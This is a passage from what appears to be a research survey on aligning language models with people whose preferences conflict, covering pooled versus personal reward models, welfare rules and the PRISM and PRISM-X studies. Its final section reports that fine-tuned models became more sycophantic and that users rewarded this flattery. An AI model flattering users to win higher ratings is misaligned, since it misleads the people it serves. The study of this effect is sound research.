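Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. They chose six groups, partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, compared with 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, so Nash learning did worse than random serving. The shared policies raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

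### When to borrow other people's data

Learning from one person's choices alone avoids this conflict, but most people supply few choices. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, analyse when adding other people's choices helps. They describe each person by a vector of weights on known features of an answer, estimated from that person's recorded comparisons. Their algorithm links two people only if the distance between their estimated vectors, plus a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates, is less than a threshold d. People with little data have wide margins, so the algorithm tends to leave them unlinked.

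If the data cover all the features well enough, the bound on a user's loss is proportional to

√(1/N) + d·√f,

where N is the number of comparisons pooled for that user and f is the fraction that came from people with different preferences. The first term is noise and the second is bias. Suppose a user has 100 comparisons and could borrow 900 from people who differ slightly. Borrowing lowers the noise term from 0.1 to 0.032 and adds a bias of 0.95d, so it improves the bound only if d is below about 0.07. For a user with 10,000 comparisons who could borrow 90,000, d would have to be below about 0.007. (The bound omits constants, so these figures only illustrate the scaling.) Borrowing is therefore most useful to people with little data, who are also the hardest to match.

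If d is no larger than the smallest difference between any two clusters of users, the bias disappears, though the algorithm also finds fewer genuine matches. In discussing their experiments, Liu and colleagues write that small thresholds merge unrelated users, but this contradicts their own linking rule and is probably a slip.

They tested the algorithm on simulated users and on judgments of Reddit post summaries by annotators who had each made more than 1,000 comparisons. On the Reddit data, its shortfall from the best policy was 83 per cent smaller than with everyone's data pooled and 86 per cent smaller than with each person's data alone. On the simulated data, it was 95 per cent smaller than with pooling but only 3 per cent smaller than with separate learning. The Reddit "best policy" was a model fitted to the full dataset, so the result shows that the algorithm recovers that model from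 fewer comparisons, not that the annotators would have been happier with the summaries.

Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm ask the user new questions, chosen to cover the features that the existing data cover worst. On the Reddit data, the shortfall after 500 such questions was 58 per cent smaller than after 500 random ones. Their analysis has no cloning term or reference model, so it covers pooling judgments but not how a policy is drawn towards other people's behaviour.

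### A policy for each person, or one policy under a welfare rule

A separate policy for each person can give them the behaviour they prefer most without anybody deciding how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. It also removes the reason to misreport preferences, since a false answer would only make that person's own policy worse. But someone must record who made each choice, and people with few recorded choices get noisy policies or have to rely on other people's data. The policies may also all start from the same reference model. Some decisions can't be made separately for each person, such as how fast to drive a car with a family in it, and an answer that helps its reader may harm somebody else.

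For shared decisions, a welfare rule makes explicit how to combine people's interests. *FairDICE* maximises a sum of logarithms, a rule known as Nash welfare, and also accepts other functions that flatten as returns grow. If we treat each objective as one person's satisfaction, a one-point gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Under Nash welfare, each person's implicit weight is one divided by their average return, and the method finds these weights during training.

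Such a rule can sacrifice little total return. In a small grid world with three goals, one for each objective, a policy that maximised total return headed mostly for the nearest goal. The Nash policy visited all three almost equally, and its total return was 5 per cent lower. Both policies learned from 300 random walks.

A welfare rule doesn't protect the policy from an unbalanced dataset, though. *FairDICE* includes an example with two actions. We can read the first as giving one person a return of 1 and another person 4, and the second as giving them 3 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the policy takes the first action 58 per cent of the time, for average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. If 70 per cent of the recorded actions are of the first kind, the penalty for departing from the data raises this to 66 per cent. If 95 per cent are, the same calculation gives 91 per cent, and the first person's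 average return drops to 1.18.

The rule also needs returns with a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't supply. If we add 10 to both of the first person's returns, the unpenalised Nash policy always takes the first action, which gives that person the worse of their two outcomes.

The rule must also specify whether outcomes should be fair on average or on each occasion. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a choice equivalent to giving two people (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). Tossing a coin between the first and last options gives each person 5 on average, and the product of those averages is 25, higher than the 16 from (4, 4). But each toss gives one person 9 and the other 1, a product of only 9, so a rule that applies Nash welfare (the product) to each outcome before averaging chooses (4, 4). Tossing a coin may be acceptable for something two people share every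 day, such as music in a car, but it is harder to defend for a decision made once.

To be fair on each occasion, the policy must track what people have already received. If the first person starts with 2 points, the products become 11, 24 and 27, and the best choice shifts from (4, 4) to (1, 9). Kim and colleagues therefore add the accumulated rewards to the state and reward each action by how much it changes the welfare of the whole outcome. Their method can also apply one curve to each outcome and another to the averages. It needs a separate numerical reward for each person at every step, but a rater who picks one of two answers supplies only that choice.

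## Experiments with people's conflicting judgments of language models

The harm from pooling people's choices depends on how much the people disagree, and a personal model can help only with disagreements that last. If someone prefers short answers one day and long ones the next, for no reason recorded in the data, a model of that person has no stable preference to learn.

### How much people differ

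In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected judgments and labeled each with an identifier for the person who made it, which many preference datasets lack. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, about what they wanted from a chatbot. The US and the UK each supplied about 300 people, in samples matched to the census, and the rest came from studies in 33 other countries.

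Each person then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 68,371 rated answers from 8,011 conversations.

The ranking of the models changed with the raters. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings.

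In the US sample, people rated the most popular model best of four only 45 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 25 per cent. Some of this variation may come from one person preferring different models for different questions. But people who opened with nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, also preferred different answers, which is better evidence that people disagree with each other.

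Kirk and colleagues (2024) also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US, groups of white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population better, but non-white participants worse, than the models chosen by representative groups.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a newer dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,000 comparisons from about 15,000 participants in five countries. In the paper's experiments, the usual ways of collecting comparisons fail to teach a model certain preferences.

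People's preferences differ in lasting ways, but these differences are hard to estimate. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM and found that participants had stable differences in how much they rewarded several features of an answer, especially its length. However, with a median of six conversations per person, the estimates for individuals were poor.

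People's stated preferences only partly predicted their ratings. Those who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. But the importance people assigned to broad attributes, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict this weight. A developer may therefore learn little from a user's preference vector over such attributes about which concrete answer that user will like.

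### Inferring a hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a list of numbers, z, which the method infers from that user's choices. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains two networks together. An encoder reads a few comparisons by one user and outputs a bell curve over possible values of z. A reward model then scores an answer using a value of z drawn from that curve, so that

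P(a beats b | z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)).

Training maximises

E[ log P(the user's choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) ),

where q is the encoder's bell curve and p is a fixed starting distribution. The first term favours values of z that explain the user's choices. The second keeps the bell curve close to the starting distribution unless the comparisons justify moving it.

A new user answers between two and eight questions from a fixed set. If they always choose the brief answer, the encoder moves z to a region where brief answers get high rewards. A policy can take z as an input, as a preference-conditioned policy takes ω, but nobody has to specify what the numbers in z mean.

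The scale of the learned rewards can vary widely between users, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each answer's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to the others in the data. This resembles the Borda count from the previous section, but for a single user it ranks answers in the same order as the original reward.

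The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. All the users are simulated.

| Simulated users | Language model | Pooled reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rankings of pets, all comparisons | GPT-2 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Two rankings of pets, conflicts only | GPT-2 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Helpfulness or honesty | GPT-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Helpfulness or honesty | Llama 2 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
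| Four different attributes | GPT-2 | 53.5 | 61.5 |

Much of the gap comes from how the comparisons were selected. For the last three rows, Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all the users agreed. If two equally common users disagree about every pair, any model that ignores the user will be right half the time, so the pooled reward could hardly have done better. When the pet data included comparisons on which users agreed, the gain was only about 5 points.

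The encoder can handle some inconsistency in a new user's answers. VPL still beat the pooled reward when a quarter of the answers were flipped at random. Its advantage disappeared when half were flipped, because the answers then carried no information.

The language experiments test only the reward model, but Poddar and colleagues also tested policies in simulated control tasks, such as moving to a user's preferred place in a maze. The policy trained on a pooled reward went to the wrong place, while the VPL policy did almost as well as one that was given the user's goal. Choosing the most informative questions halved the number a new user had to answer.

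### Sorting people into types

A mixture method assumes a few hidden types and trains a policy for each. It can build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which TORA uses to train its planners. DPO needs no separate reward model because it treats κ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward for an answer y, where π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) combines DPO with expectation-maximisation, which alternates two steps. The expectation step holds the policies fixed and calculates the probability that each recorded choice came from each type. The maximisation step then updates each type's policy, giving more weight to choices that probably came from that type. The paper proves that the process converges, but it may not reach the best solution.

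Suppose two types of person are equally common. Under the current policies, the first type would choose a detailed answer over a brief one 80 per cent of the time, and the second type would do so 20 per cent of the time. One person chooses the detailed answer in three of four comparisons. The likelihood of these choices is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 for the first type and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.006 for the second, so the person belongs to the first type with probability 0.94. Their four choices then get weight 0.94 in updating the first policy and 0.06 in updating the second.

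This calculation requires a record of which choices came from the same person. If half of all anonymous choices favour detail, there may be two opposed groups, or everybody may be indifferent. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of methods cannot use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much people's rewards vary, and shows that two comparisons per person can be enough. With the two types above, a person's two choices would match 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if everybody were indifferent.

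A toy simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two annotators without annotator identifiers. It used the correct model of how the annotators made their choices, which a developer with real data doesn't have.

Choices between two answers may also give too little information to tell the groups apart. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this argument to Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend richer feedback, such as comparisons among three answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice can hide indifference, so apparent disagreement may not come from lasting differences between people.

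### Reward models for real people

Gains are much smaller on real judgments than on simulated ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane et al., 2026) compares two methods that learn several reward functions and blend them differently for each person. The earlier method, LoRe, uses non-negative weights that sum to one, like ω. The paper's own method allows negative weights and splits each person's weights into a shared part and an individual part. Removing the individual part shows how much it contributed.

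For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, a standard reward model predicted 64 per cent of choices, LoRe 61 per cent and the new method 67 per cent. Removing the new method's individual part changed the result by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the gain came from what people had in common. The individual part did not help even for the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons. For new users, fitting it to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

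The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On simulated users who often disagreed, a shared reward predicted 52 per cent of choices and personal rewards predicted 91 per cent. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial conflict between two groups to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to about 83 per cent. Real people may still have individual preferences that are weaker or that this reward model's internal features do not capture.

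They also found an error in the data preparation for LoRe, which had put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers but not the preferred ones. A model could therefore identify the preferred answer from its formatting. Correcting the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the standard reward model's.

In their reanalysis of PRISM, Chen and colleagues similarly found that personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better pooled model improved it by 1.11 points.

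The results are less clear on *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met these requirements and one that did not. Across three subject areas, a pooled reward model picked the right answer 58 to 61 per cent of the time, and VPL did so 58 to 67 per cent of the time. Group preference optimisation, which learns from a few choices by members of a group, scored 59 to 68 per cent. PAL, another personalisation method, did no better than chance.

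Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 72 to 76 per cent, although it received no information about the user. Human raters had scored the preferred answers 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for general helpfulness on a five-point scale, so a model could often succeed without knowing anything about the user. Adding a user's raw history lowered accuracy. Using a separate network to turn the history into a list of likely requirements usually reversed this drop, and often gave better results than using no history.

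These methods normally learn from several choices per user, but the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. They also used six reward models to train or steer a small language model, and a larger model judged the answers. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark correlated at only 0.26 to 0.37 with the quality of the resulting answers. With six models, this could easily be chance.

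People too find it difficult to judge whether an answer suits somebody else. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about personalised answers, and that reward models' scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at about 0.3.

### Language models judged by their own users

In the strongest test, people use a model trained on their own past judgments. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years after they gave their ratings. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which.

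One model was an ordinary Llama with 8 billion parameters. The "pooled" model was that Llama after DPO training on all users' PRISM choices. The "personal" model was trained on the same data but also received ten learned input vectors for each user, made by blending a set of components that all users share. The "prompted" model was an untuned Llama with a description of the user in its instructions.

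| Model | First answer chosen as best (%) | Rating after conversation, compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) | Length of first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8 | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | +4.3 | 355 |
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 0 | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7 | −3.6 | 262 |

Pooled training therefore achieved three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the pooled and personal models did not differ reliably when participants ranked the models after the conversations. Participants preferred longer first answers, which explains much of the pooled model's advantage and of the prompted model's poor result. The personal model still had an advantage over the ordinary one when the results were adjusted for length.

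The pooled model beat the ordinary one, even though training on people who want contradictory things could have diluted the result for each of them. Kirk and colleagues (2026) suggest that users share many preferences and that some of the rest can be inferred from their questions. If people with similar tastes ask similar questions, a pooled model can learn to answer each group differently without knowing who is asking. DPO also keeps both trained models close to the same reference model, which may have narrowed the difference between them. The prompting result is weak evidence about current frontier systems, because the Llama models were small and the prompts were not optimised.

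Simulated participants were a poor substitute for real individuals. When GPT-4o played each participant using that person's conversations, its overall ranking of the four models was nearly the same as people's. But it picked the same favourite as the real person in only 40 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. VPL's simulated users are even simpler because each follows a fixed rule.

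### Comparisons of behaviour from several policies

A comparison depends on who produced the options as well as on who judged them. Suppose turning left is worth 20 points if a skilled driver continues from there but only 5 if a clumsy one does, while turning right is worth 10 either way. If the clumsy driver turns left in one drive and right in another, a judge will prefer the drive that turned right. A learner that assumes both drives came from an expert will wrongly conclude that turning left is a mistake.

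Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, address this by labelling each clip with the policy π that produced it. They score an action by

Q^π(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q^π is the expected return if π continues and V* is the expected return of the best policy from the same state. An earlier method, contrastive preference learning, uses the best policy in both terms, so it treats every clip as expert behaviour.

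The test used six simulated robot-arm tasks, and a trained critic supplied the comparisons. The mixed data added behaviour from policies that succeeded 20 or 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the learned policies' average success rates, in per cent, across the six tasks, with each clip compared only once.

| Method | Original data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-labelled learning | 72 | 66 |
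| Learned reward with offline Q-learning | 69 | 58 |
| Imitation of preferred clips | 55 | 44 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 51 | 40 |

Every method did worse on the mixed data, and policy labels helped most there. Without the true labels, Cho and colleagues assumed that each clip came from a policy that always took the recorded actions. This assumption lowered performance a little on the original data and considerably on the mixed data. The new method did not lead everywhere, since learning a reward first did better on three of the six tasks on the mixed data in the table.

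The policies differed in skill but had the same objective, and one critic evaluated them all. The experiment therefore supports recording who produced each option, but it doesn't measure the effect of conflicting preferences among judges.

### Flattery and entrenchment

A system fitted to each user's ratings may learn to say what that person likes to hear. In *PRISM-X*, a language model scored the conversations for several traits from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 higher on acting like a friend. Users gave higher ratings when either trait was stronger. At equal length, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

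If that association is causal, sycophancy accounts for about 1.1 of the roughly 7 rating points by which the fine-tuned models beat the other two. More specific answers account for about 2.2. So sycophancy was probably part of the models' appeal, but not the largest part.

These figures combine the personal and pooled models, so they do not show that fitting each user makes flattery worse. A pooled model can also learn to flatter, because a user's message often reveals their opinion, and agreeing with each user pleases people on both sides of an issue. A personal model could learn that its user dislikes flattery, but it could also learn opinions that the user's current message doesn't reveal.

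There is less evidence about entrenchment. When Kirk and colleagues (2026) showed participants what they had wanted from a chatbot two years earlier, 92 per cent agreed that it still described their preferences. That suggests old ratings can stay useful, but the participants had not spent those two years using a model fitted to them. The experiment took an average of 52 minutes, too short to reveal dependence or a narrowing of someone's views.

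Asking people openly for their preferences only partly answers the objection. Participants rated such methods 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from things like chat history 53. But ratings of answers were among the most acceptable sources of information, and those ratings also rewarded the flattery.

Another reply is to limit which preferences a system may serve. Kirk and colleagues (2024) note that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or other people's. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* does not recommend steering models towards every preference that its data can represent. Somebody must set the limits for all users, including those who disagree about them, and using separate models would not settle their disagreement.
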